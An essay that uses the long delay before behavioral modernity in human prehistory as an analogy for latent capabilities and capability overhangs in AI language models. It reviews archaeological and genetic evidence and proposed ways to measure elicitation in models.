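# Latent Capacity and Delayed Expression: Behavioral Modernity as a Model for Capability Overhangs in AI

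## The long delay before modern human behavior and the question it raises about AI

A latent capability is an ability that an AI model has but that its usual use or testing does not show. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems, and judges whether the results are acceptable. Latent capabilities matter for safety because users keep finding new instructions, tools and tasks to give the model after release, including some that the testers never tried. How likely is a model judged safe at release to do something dangerous later, even if ordinary use does not change the model itself? Would the danger grow slowly enough for people to notice, or appear more or less at once?

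Human prehistory seems to contain a similar case. People with roughly modern anatomy lived in Africa for well over a hundred thousand years before behavioral modernity appears consistently in the archaeological record. Archaeologists use this term for behaviors, such as using symbols and making varied, complex tools, that they take as signs that people lived like recent foragers. If those early people could already have made everything their descendants made, then an ability can go unused for a very long time and emerge when circumstances change, without any change in the brain. Whether they could have is far from certain, and depends first on the dates.

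### The human timeline

The oldest fossils that researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) puts them at about 305,000 years. *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Richter, Grün and colleagues, 2017) reports an age of 315,000 ± 34,000 years for flints from the same layer, based on when fire last heated them. A tooth from one of the jaws was dated to 286,000 ± 32,000 years. These two ranges overlap, but their margins are too wide to date the site more precisely than about 300,000 years ago.

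*New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) reports that these people had faces almost indistinguishable from ours, but their braincases were long and low rather than round. Researchers commonly count fossils from Omo Kibish and Herto in Ethiopia, about 195,000 and 160,000 years old, as the first anatomically modern humans, and the familiar figure of 200,000 years for the age of our species is based on finds of that age. Even that date may be too early, because Sterelny and Hiscock say the full set of traits (large brain, round skull, small face, chin) did not appear until roughly 100,000 years ago, perhaps 200,000 years after Jebel Irhoud.

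In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) used CT scans to study the inner surface of the braincase in 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape changed gradually and reached today's range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, when modern behavior was becoming common. This counts against treating the brain as fixed throughout the delay. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, the researchers argue that changes in early brain development were key to the evolution of human cognition. The fossils do not settle the matter, because the inside of a skull is only indirect evidence of what its owner could think or learn.

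The Middle Stone Age, an African archaeological period, began about 300,000 years ago, around the time of the Jebel Irhoud fossils, and lasted until about 30,000 years ago. Some of its techniques spread early and widely, according to Sterelny and Hiscock. Toolmakers shaped a block of stone so that one blow would detach a flake of roughly predictable form. They also fixed stone points to handles and used stone from relatively distant sources. Later inventions tended to be local, and many did not last. From about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, people at Varsche River in southern Africa made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way before working it. Later finds there look much like those from other sites in the region.

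Ornaments are older than earlier accounts allow. *The Origins of Fashion* (d'Errico and Rigaud, 2026) dates the first ones to about 160,000 years ago in North Africa, where people collected seashells with natural holes and hung them up with little further work. *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (Campmas, Lebon and colleagues, 2026) identifies Bizmoune Cave in Morocco as the oldest known site, at more than 147,000 years. Shell beads are still rare in the Middle Stone Age, and most sites have a few, or dozens at best. The largest African collection of the period, from El Mnasra, also in Morocco, has about 280 shells from a single layer.

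Blombos Cave, on the South African coast, is the site most often cited in arguments about early symbols. About 75,000 years ago, people there deliberately pierced shells and engraved cross-hatched patterns on pieces of ochre, an iron-rich pigment. *An abstract drawing from the 73,000-year-old levels at Blombos Cave, South Africa* (2018) describes a cross-hatched design drawn on a stone flake with an ochre crayon. Older ornaments have since been found elsewhere, but Blombos has evidence of an unusual number of supposedly modern behaviors in one place.

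The finds then become scarcer. In *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) write that the markers of modern behavior "disappear" between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return in a more stable and widespread form from about 40,000 years ago. "Disappear" is too strong even on their own evidence, because they also list a striking set of modern traits at Klasies River in South Africa from about 70,000 to 65,000 years ago. Sterelny and Hiscock describe two southern African traditions, the Still Bay, from about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago, and the later Howiesons Poort, in which small standardized arrowheads replaced the earlier stone spearheads. Some of the gaps may also exist because older sites are less likely to survive and small populations leave less behind.

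The Upper Paleolithic began in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. A fuller set of modern behaviors appeared there fairly quickly: realistic art, body decoration in many materials, bone and antler tools, better hunting gear, and musical pipes. Until about 60,000 years ago, people had made beads from only a few of the hundreds of kinds of seashell available to them, and *Symbolic innovation at the onset of the Upper Paleolithic in Eurasia* reports a clear change in variety afterwards. On Powell and colleagues' dates, northeast Asia lacked the fuller set of behaviors until about 22,000 years ago, and in Australia such behavior became widespread only around 20,000 years ago or later.

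So how long was the delay? It depends on when one starts the clock and when one stops it.

| Start | End | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest fossils assigned to *Homo sapiens*, about 305,000 years ago | Upper Paleolithic, about 45,000 years ago | about 260,000 years |
| Omo Kibish fossils, about 195,000 years ago | Upper Paleolithic, about 45,000 years ago | about 150,000 years |
| Full set of modern anatomical traits, about 100,000 years ago | Upper Paleolithic, about 45,000 years ago | about 55,000 years |
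| Omo Kibish fossils, about 195,000 years ago | First shell ornaments, about 160,000 years ago | about 35,000 years |

The longest of these delays is more than seven times the shortest, and the same excavated evidence can support either, depending on what counts as a modern body and what counts as modern behavior. Anyone who cites "the delay" as a fact about human evolution has already chosen a definition of each.

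### The sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew gave the puzzle its best-known name, the sapient paradox. On the page for his talk in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, hosted by CARTA, a research center for the study of human origins, he asks, "So what took so long?" His estimate of the delay is longer than most. He finds the early signs of "mind" at places like Blombos meagre, treats the cave art of Ice Age Europe as an exception, and sees few radical changes in behavior until people began farming and living in villages, a little over 10,000 years ago. If the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago, that leaves about 190,000 years to explain.

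In *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy, Renfrew (2006) argued that humans began behaving in their new way long after they evolved. In other species, Renfrew holds, genes determine behavior, and behavior changes little over hundreds of thousands of years, so one would expect a new kind of animal to start behaving in its new way soon after it evolves. The main human dispersal out of Africa took place about 60,000 years ago, and the groups that left for Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas lost contact with one another. Yet their descendants all share the same capacity for language, which is hard to explain unless their common ancestors had it before they parted. Renfrew concludes that a child born today differs very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. Since the genes had hardly changed, cities, writing and warfare must be products of culture.

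This argument is good for the last 60,000 years but much weaker for the time before, because a capacity that all humans shared by the dispersal could have evolved at any point up to it. The best-supported part of Renfrew's delay is therefore the period between the dispersal and farming. The earlier period that includes Blombos, which most people have in mind when they speak of behavioral modernity, partly overlaps with the time when brain shape was still changing.

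Explanations of the earlier delay fall into three groups. Richard Klein, in a passage reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), defends the revolution account, in which a genetic mutation made fully modern behavior possible around 50,000 years ago. In the same handout, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks defend the gradualist account, in which Africans developed modern behaviors piece by piece over a much longer time and the delay is largely an illusion created by a Eurocentric view of the past. Powell and colleagues propose a demographic account, in which people had the capacity all along, but complex skills took hold only where groups were numerous enough and in close enough contact to sustain them.

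Any lesson about AI depends on which of these explanations is correct. If Klein is right, behavior changed because brains changed, and the Upper Paleolithic is not an example of a latent ability.

### How a language model is made and used

The AI side of the comparison concerns language models, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of every possible next "token", a fragment of text that is often a word or part of one. It calculates these probabilities using a very large collection of numbers called weights, so changing the weights changes the probabilities for the same text.

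Training sets the model's weights. In the main training run, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuning is further training of this model. The developer might train it on examples of helpful answers, or let it attempt problems and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

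Once training stops, one can write what the model does as

*P*(next token | context; *w*)

where *w* stands for the weights and the context is all the text the model has to work with at that moment. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to set it a task. The context includes the prompt, along with any standing instructions from the developer, any documents the user has attached, and everything the model has written so far. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context, and runs the calculation again for the token after that. In ordinary use *w* never changes. The behavior can still vary enormously, because the context does, and because two runs on the same context can pick different tokens.

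Models also use tools through the context. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search or for code to be run. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context for the model to use. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A scaffold for programming might give the model a task, run the code it writes, return the error messages, prompt the model to try again, and save notes to a file. If the model resumes the task the next day, it has information about the first day's work only because the scaffold has put those notes back into the context.

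Main training and fine-tuning change a model's weights, while prompts, context, tools and scaffolds do not. In practice this distinction is a little harder to apply, because a company can fine-tune a model after release and keep selling it under the same name, and if a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them further.

Developers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Running a benchmark does not change the model's weights, but the score depends on the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts as well as the model, though people often describe it as a property of the model alone. Safety tests have the same limitation, because they sample how one set of weights behaves in the contexts that testers thought of and had the resources to test, and users will introduce others after release. A "capability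 overhang" is the gap between what a trained model is seen to do and what it could do if someone spent a stated budget on drawing out its abilities.

In the analogy with prehistory, a model's weights correspond to the inherited brain. Prompts, tools and scaffolds correspond to companions, teachers and equipment, and test results correspond to the archaeological record. Both kinds of evidence show only some of what was done and nothing of what could have been done. The analogy is imperfect in ways that may matter. Human brains may have kept evolving during the delay, and a person's brain changes as the person learns, whereas a model's weights do not change with use. The analogy's worth has to be tested against what archaeologists know about early humans and what experiments show about models.

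## What it means for a capacity to be present but unexpressed

Someone who speaks French at an English-speaking dinner table has an ability that the other guests can't see. Someone who could learn French in a year also has an unused ability of a sort, but couldn't speak French at that dinner. AI researchers use the word "latent" for both kinds of case, and for others. The cases differ in what someone has to add before the ability shows.

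### Four things called latent

In the simplest case, a model shows the ability as soon as someone prompts it differently. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that three language models produced little "non-causal" content, such as supernatural events, in response to standard story and problem-solving prompts, but did so with completion rates of 80 to 87 percent when explicitly told to. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls an ability "latent" if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training first. It also requires good average scores over many similar questions and prompts, so a success that disappears after slight rewording does not count.

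Philosophers have long analyzed human abilities in terms of trying, so that a person can swim if they would succeed at swimming if they tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this analysis to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are the paper's, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as trying for a program. A model that receives a chess position with no instructions may continue with a commentary on the game, which is no evidence about how well it plays.

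A model may also succeed only once in many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability *p* that a model solves them in one attempt. Below a very low threshold, success is practically impossible. Above a much higher one, the model is reliable. Between the two, successes may be lucky guesses. With *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a model with *p* = 0.001 has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. But a program that types random four-digit codes will also open a lock eventually, without knowing the code. Rare successes are evidence of an ability when they occur far more often than they would by random guessing.

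Some abilities appear only with outside aids, such as a search engine or a scaffold that stores notes. In its loosest use, "latent" describes an ability that a model lacks but would learn from a little fine-tuning, as a good pianist might learn the organ.

A reasonable way to decide whether a model already had an ability is to look at where the information needed for the task comes from. A new wording of the prompt specifies which task to do but not how to do it, so any skill it brings out was already present. A skill that rarely succeeds also counts if it does better than guessing, although whoever picks out the successful attempts supplies some of the information. When the model relies on an outside aid, only the skill of using the aid was already present. An ability that the model learns quickly was not present, unless the training supplied so little information that it can only have pointed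 to something the model could already do.

Safety testers have reason to worry about all of these, because users have tools and can fine-tune any model whose weights are public. The distinction still affects who could use a dangerous ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a model a new one takes more information and is easier to predict.

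### The zone of latent solutions

Researchers who study apes use a stricter idea of latent capacity called the zone of latent solutions, the set of behaviors that an individual could invent without copying how anyone else does them. Claudio Tennie and others proposed it in 2009. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue that the cultures of chimpanzees and other great apes consist largely or entirely of such behaviors. Some wild chimpanzees, for instance, use a tool to scoop algae out of the water. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports that two chimpanzees with no experience of scooping each came up with it independently, although it looks like a tradition that the young learn by imitation.

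On this account, company still affects how often a behavior appears, though usually not its form. A chimpanzee that sees others busy near the water is more likely to go there and experiment. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* describes latent solutions as the joint product of genes, surroundings and sometimes complex thinking, not as instincts.

Tennie and colleagues use two party games to explain how repeated invention differs from copying. In the telephone game, each player whispers a sentence to the next, and errors build up until "The fox jumps over the fence" may end as "chicken soup". In their variant, players only tap the next player on the shoulder, and a separate helper then whispers the original sentence to the player who was tapped. The sentence stays nearly the same from player to player, though no player has copied another. Similar behavior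 across a group therefore does not prove copying. Tools at one chimpanzee site show that nut-cracking has kept the same basic form for at least 4,300 years, which fits repeated invention better than a long chain of imperfect copies. Tennie and colleagues acknowledge that stability alone is not conclusive, since a technique that is hard to improve may also stay the same when copied.

Cumulative culture lies outside the zone by definition. People copy a technique they could not have worked out alone, improve it a little, and pass it on. After enough rounds, the result is something that "no single human individual could invent on their own", according to a definition quoted in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*. One can test for this, at least in imagination, with a "cultural island", by considering whether a particular language, ritual or technology would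 reappear among children who grew up with no access to it.

If bone tools and pierced ornaments were within the zone of latent solutions, any capable person could have invented them, and their long absence in prehistory needs some explanation, such as a lack of need. If they were products of cumulative culture, no individual could have invented them alone, however modern their brain. Sterelny and Hiscock argue that as social learning became cumulative, human ways of life depended less and less on what individuals could do by themselves. On their view, a change in the archaeological record is weak evidence of a change in people's innate abilities.

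It is hard to establish where the zone ends, because whether a behavior counts as inside it depends on how long researchers wait for it to appear, and in what conditions. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that released food if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and pushed it shut. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill, all of them after watching a successful animal at least nine times. This is good evidence against the claim that apes cannot copy know-how, but weaker evidence that the skill lay outside the zone, because a longer trial might have produced an inventor. The evidence on nut-cracking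 is also mixed. Some captive primates have invented it unaided, while a community of wild chimpanzees failed to do so in more than a year with all the materials at hand.

### Four hard cases

People 100,000 years ago could not have read on request, because writing systems are a product of cumulative culture and there was nothing yet to read. At most, a child born then and raised today could have learned to read at school. Even that is uncertain, because Renfrew's argument from shared ancestry reaches back only about 60,000 years and brain shape was still changing before that. The child would have had a capacity to learn, and the school would have supplied the alphabet, the spelling and years of practice. Sterelny and Hiscock include literacy among the things that give people new powers of thought as well as new things to think about. If they are right, the school would have built a new ability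 rather than uncovered a latent one.

A person with a calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers in seconds. The person knows that the problem calls for multiplication and which keys to press, and the calculator does the arithmetic, so the ability to multiply that fast belongs to the two together. Pencil and paper only hold the intermediate results while the person does every step. AI scaffolds contain both kinds of aid. A notes file works like the paper, and a connection to a ready-made chess program works like the calculator.

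A prompt can also contain the whole method for solving a problem. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies language models that also handle other inputs such as images, separates what the model contributes from what the prompt contributes by measuring success on individual steps of a task. It tests a step with nothing added ("natural capability"), with correct results for the steps it depends on ("intrinsic capability"), and with false results for those steps ("resilience capability"). Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of problems unaided and 85 percent once the prompt sets out the method. The model could already carry out the steps in most cases but could seldom find them. Reporting only the 85 percent would credit the model with work that the writer of the prompt did, though that figure is still the relevant one for a user who can copy the method from a textbook.

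If a prompt may contain anything, every ability is latent in every computer. A laptop with no software can in principle run any program, but nobody would say it has a latent ability to play chess like a champion. Language models are general computers in the same sense. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt contains a program, which is a list of simple instructions such as moving one place left or writing a 1. The network carries these out one at a time and records its progress as text.

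Qiu and colleagues designed their network for the proof and assumed exact arithmetic, but ordinary commercial models can do something similar. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found one prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate any computer. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same result for Llama 4 with a system of 1,857 rules, using a prompt that an automated search found by trial and error.

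*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that prompts can make even a transformer with random weights reproduce a standard statistical method for estimating a function from examples. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), random networks reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks when only the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back were trained. Though sound, these results are no reason to expect surprises from a released model, since most of what the network ends up doing comes from the prompt or the added training. Calling an ability latent is informative only if one limits what the prompt, the tool or the training may supply.

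### Counting what training supplies

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to count this for fine-tuning. Their measure starts from surprise. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. As fine-tuning works through *n* training examples, one records the model's surprise at each correct answer just before the weights change in response to it. The excess description length (EDL) is then

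EDL = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

where *s*₁ is the surprise at the first answer, *s*₂ at the second, and so on, and *L* is the finished model's average surprise at new examples of the same kind. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that remains even after training. What is left is the information from the training data that improved the model's predictions on examples it had not seen.

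"Description length" is the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one by one, in a code that uses few bits for answers to which the model already assigns high probability. After each answer, both update their copies in the same way, so Bob ends up with the same model as Alice. The number of bits that went into improving the model is the number Alice sent minus the number it would still take to send *n* new answers using the finished model.

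Two hypothetical models both start with 8 bits of surprise per answer and end with 1 bit after training on the same 100 examples. One drops to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is (8 + 99) − 100 = 7 bits. The other stays at 8 bits for 50 examples before it drops, so its EDL is (400 + 50) − 100 = 350 bits. The two models would perform the same on tests before and after training, but Donoway and colleagues would take the small EDL as a sign of elicitation and the large one as a sign of teaching.

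One of their toy models shows how a single example can achieve so much. A learner has a list of possible rules, only one of which is right, and each rule gives a different answer to the first question. If there are eight rules, the correct answer carries 3 bits and eliminates the other seven, so the learner makes no mistakes from then on. A trained model can be in a similar position with the question "What is 2 + 2?", because "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all sensible replies. The model can already do the arithmetic, and one example is enough to identify the kind of reply the user wants.

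The two processes should also differ in how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls steadily with elicitation but may rise at first with teaching, because a model that must learn many separate pieces cannot do the whole task until it has seen nearly all of them. Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in fine-tuning experiments on several model families.

EDL depends on the training procedure, so one can compare results only when the procedure is the same. It applies to fine-tuning on examples with correct answers, and Donoway and colleagues say that training by reward would need further theory. Early in training, a model that is only learning a format, such as beginning every reply with "The answer is", can produce a misleading signal unless one scores the answer alone. One also cannot tell from EDL how the model arrives at its predictions.

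A one-line prompt might bring out an ability that was fully present and still take years to find. A 40-bit password is also short, but someone who has to guess it faces about a trillion possibilities.

### The overhang depends on the budget

The capability overhang takes this effort into account. The notation below is new here:

*O*(*C*) = max *S*(*e*) − *S*(*e*₀), taken over all elicitation methods *e* that cost no more than *C*

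*S*(*e*) is the model's score on a set of tasks when someone uses method *e*, and *e*₀ is the standard test. The overhang is the best score anyone could get from the model for a cost of *C*, minus its score on the standard test. The following invented numbers are for a model that scores 20 percent on a standard test of hacking tasks.

| Budget *C* | Best method within the budget | Score | Overhang *O*(*C*) |
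|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Standard test | 20% | 0 points |
| $100 | Better prompt | 35% | 15 points |
| $5,000 | Many attempts, with a program that checks them | 50% | 30 points |
| $100,000 | Purpose-built scaffold | 75% | 55 points |

A tester with $100 and a tester with $100,000 would report very different overhangs for the same model, and both could be right. The overhang never shrinks as the budget grows, since a richer tester can still use the cheap methods. Because nobody can try every method, any measured overhang is a minimum.

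Costs also fall. If the team that built the scaffold posts it online, the next user gets it for almost nothing, and the overhang at $100 rises from 15 points to 55 with no change in the weights. But a large overhang does not prove that the model alone had the ability, because the score includes whatever the tools contributed. If a method involves writing the solution into the prompt, *C* should include the cost of working out that solution.

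Informal estimates of the gap also depend on an assumed computing budget. A commenter on the forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since the release of GPT-4, because further training by trial and reward has brought out much of the capability that was easy to reach. The commenter assumes that users running the model use about as much computing power as that training did, and allows that the gap may be larger for messy real-world tasks whose results are hard to check.

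### Two uses of "capability overhang"

The term's meaning in AI policy differs from this definition, but an earlier meaning is closer to it. In *Import AI 310*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the term for abilities that nobody had discovered (Clark, 2022). He was commenting on a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, at which small models are very bad and larger ones much better. Researchers knew of these only because someone had built a benchmark and run it, so Clark asked what else the models could do that nobody had thought to test for. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think". The list supports this worry, but the number of abilities that tests have found doesn't show how many they have missed. Clark was still using the phrase in *Import AI 438*, which refers to a "cyber capability overhang" (Clark, 2025).

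"Compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" are also different. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, another forum post, finds no agreed definition of either term and suggests that the best candidate is a situation in which developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger. This definition concerns models that developers could train next, not hidden abilities in an existing model.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term for the difference between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. In the accompanying announcement, *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) describes it as a gap between the people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. OpenAI and its heaviest users already know about these abilities, and the proposed remedy is wider and more skilled use. Clark's overhang is the greater problem for a safety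 test, because the testers may be as unaware of the ability as everyone else.

OpenAI's main figure is that a power user, at the 95th percentile, uses about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median user on the same paid plan. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much. "Thinking capabilities" here means the number of tokens a model generates while reasoning towards an answer, so the figure measures how much work people give the models. People who use seven times as many tokens may send more messages or have harder problems, and the comparison does not show how much better the median user's results could be. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do.

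## Sudden change or slow accumulation in the archaeological record

For tens of thousands of years, early humans left few traces of modern behavior. Either they lacked the capacity for it, or they had the capacity and seldom expressed it. Richard Klein, who argues that modern behavior appeared suddenly, thinks they lacked the capacity.

### The case for a late change in the brain

Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, lists ten kinds of behavior that become visible between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People began shaping bone, ivory and shell into standard tools such as needles and awls. They made undeniable art, built elaborate hearths, fished, buried some of their dead with ceremony, and moved good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometers. They also settled the coldest parts of Eurasia. Klein thinks the simplest explanation for so many changes at once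 is a single change in the brain.

Klein contrasts this with the previous two and a half million years. The oldest stone tools date from about when brains began to grow, and some later advances in toolmaking roughly coincided with increases in brain size. Until about 50,000 years ago, bodies and behavior changed slowly and together. After that, bodies stayed much the same while behavior changed faster and faster, as one would expect if people had gained a new ability to innovate. Brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so Klein attributes this ability to a change in their internal organization, which he suggests made rapid, fully modern speech possible.

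The theory also accounts for where people lived. Humans who looked modern or nearly modern were in Africa and Israel by about 100,000 years ago but spread no further for tens of thousands of years. Neanderthals, their close relatives in Eurasia, may have replaced them in Israel. When modern humans did spread, they replaced the Neanderthals, and Klein infers that they had gained an advantage their ancestors lacked. The dates available in 1995 fit a spread from Africa into Europe. People made ostrich eggshell beads at Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya by 46,000 years ago, and modern traits reached southeastern Europe about 43,000 years ago and western Europe two or three thousand years later.

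The break in the archaeological record is sharpest in Europe. Mellars (1996), in *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, describes changes there in about eight areas of life. Neanderthal toolmaking had barely changed in some 200,000 years, whereas the modern humans who arrived changed their tools noticeably every 3,000 to 5,000 years or less. They played bone flutes, wore shells from as far as 300 kilometers away, and carved ivory figures, including a man with an animal's head.

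Mellars does not think a change in the brain is needed to explain all of this. Denser populations could have led to larger groups, more specialized roles and firmer territorial boundaries, and so to a greater need for ornaments that showed who belonged where. He thinks more complex language almost certainly mattered too, but he assumes no difference in innate intelligence. He acknowledges that the European record shows only a "before and after", since the newcomers' ancestors had been separate from the Neanderthals' for at least 300,000 years. Modern behavior could have taken 100,000 years to develop in Africa and still look sudden in France if migrants brought it there fully formed.

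Klein openly acknowledges the evidence against his theory. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, excavators found beads, shaped bone and the remains of probable huts alongside teeth that look Neanderthal. The Neanderthals may have copied their new modern human neighbors, but that would mean they were capable of this behavior, and Klein has no compelling explanation for why so few adopted it. People may have reached Australia by 60,000 years ago, which would have required crossing at least 80 kilometers of open sea some 10,000 years before the change he proposes. Barbed bone points from Katanda in central Africa may be more than 90,000 years old.

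The southern African finds, such as the pierced shells and engraved ochre from Blombos, are also too early for Klein's account. He accepts such evidence only when it consists of fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented layers, because younger objects can slip into older layers and accidents sometimes resemble art. This rule is sensible for a single scratched bone but much harder to use against Blombos, where the same cross-hatching recurs on several pieces.

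### What geneticists have found

A mutation begins in one person. If everyone alive today has it, that person's descendants must have carried it into every human population, including any that had already moved away.

Klein's mutation hypothesis faces a serious problem even within Africa. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in South Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. They estimate that these people's ancestors separated from all other known populations around 300,000 years ago. They found no sign of genes arriving from eastern or western Africa until about 1,300 years ago, and think detectable inflow was unlikely for at least 150,000 years before that. A mutation that arose in East Africa 50,000 years ago should therefore have missed them, yet nobody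 supposes that they lacked a mental capacity that other humans had.

There are two possible answers to this problem. A very useful gene can spread through a handful of migrants, too few to leave a noticeable trace in the genome as a whole. The mutation could also have arisen in southern Africa and spread outwards, since Jakobsson and colleagues think people may have carried genes north from there as early as 70,000 years ago. That would fit the finds from Blombos, but it would make the mutation much older than Klein proposes.

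When a gene spreads quickly through a whole species, the DNA on either side of it spreads too, so people end up unusually alike in that part of the genome. Geneticists have found no sign of this happening just before 50,000 years ago, according to Meneganzin and Currie (2022) in *Behavioural modernity, investigative disintegration & Rubicon expectation*.

Two promising genes have also proved disappointing. Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* presented German research on FOXP2, a gene involved in language, as support for Klein's theory. But geneticists later found the human version in Neanderthals too, as the archaeologist John Shea points out in American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011). The other gene, TKTL1, has a variant that increases the production of neurons in the frontal lobe, which earlier work had found in 99.97 percent of modern human gene copies and in no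 Neanderthals. But Jakobsson and colleagues report that the older version has a frequency of 32 percent among the Khoe-San, the Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, so people can evidently be fully modern without the newer one. The older version was nearly as common in ancient Khoe-San genomes.

TKTL1 is not the only such case. Of 113 protein-changing variants that geneticists had thought universal in modern humans, 24 vary among just 25 Khoe-San people. Among the changes shared by everyone sampled by Jakobsson and colleagues, the clearest pattern concerned the kidneys. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that many different combinations of genes can produce a modern human.

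Some studies do find recent genetic change related to the brain. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* reports that variants associated with brain size, intelligence and psychiatric disorders tend to be younger than those associated with other traits. Many arose between about 300,000 and 2,000 years ago. *The genetic architecture of human cerebellar morphology* finds a similar excess of recent mutations among 548 variants associated with the shape of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These findings support Klein only weakly. Researchers find such variants by comparing living people who differ from one another, and a variant that many people lack cannot have given everyone the capacity for modern behavior. The dates also span almost 300,000 years, which is far too wide a range to show a sudden change within it.

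*Brain region-specific effects of nearly fixed sapiens-derived alleles* is more relevant because it examines variants that nearly all living people carry and Neanderthals lacked. These variants tend to lie in parts of the genome that natural selection has favored, and they may have affected the cerebellum. Some may control when genes are active instead of altering a protein, and Jakobsson and colleagues leave open the possibility that such changes mattered most in the latest steps of human evolution.

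The genetic evidence makes a single late mutation unlikely, but both it and the slow change in brain shape are compatible with many small changes over a long time. It is unclear how much brain shape matters, since *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* notes that DNA inherited from Neanderthals influences the inner shape of the skull in people today.

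### Traits that appeared piecemeal

There may have been no sudden revolution in human behavior. In an abstract reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000) argue that blades, bone tools, specialized hunting, the use of seafood or fish, long-distance trade, pigment and art all appear at African sites tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. The sites are far apart in space and time, so the traits did not arrive together. On this account, people took these traits to other parts of the world only after the full set had developed in Africa.

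Their account still ties behavior to biology. They say the first signs of modern behavior appear with the Middle Stone Age and with fossils that some researchers assign to a separate species, *Homo helmei*. If those fossils count as *Homo sapiens*, our species and the first signs of modern behavior appeared together, between 300,000 and 250,000 years ago. There would then be hardly any delay, and prehistory would offer no example of a capacity that went unused for 100,000 years.

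Later work has not found steady accumulation either. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region. Innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods, with long stretches in which little changed. They argue that people had similar mental capacities but lived in different circumstances, and that the size and connectedness of populations played a key role. Their reading of the African record is the most favorable to the idea of latent capacity. But an uneven record does not prove that capacities were equal, because people might have been able to invent beads but lacked some other ability needed to keep the practice going.

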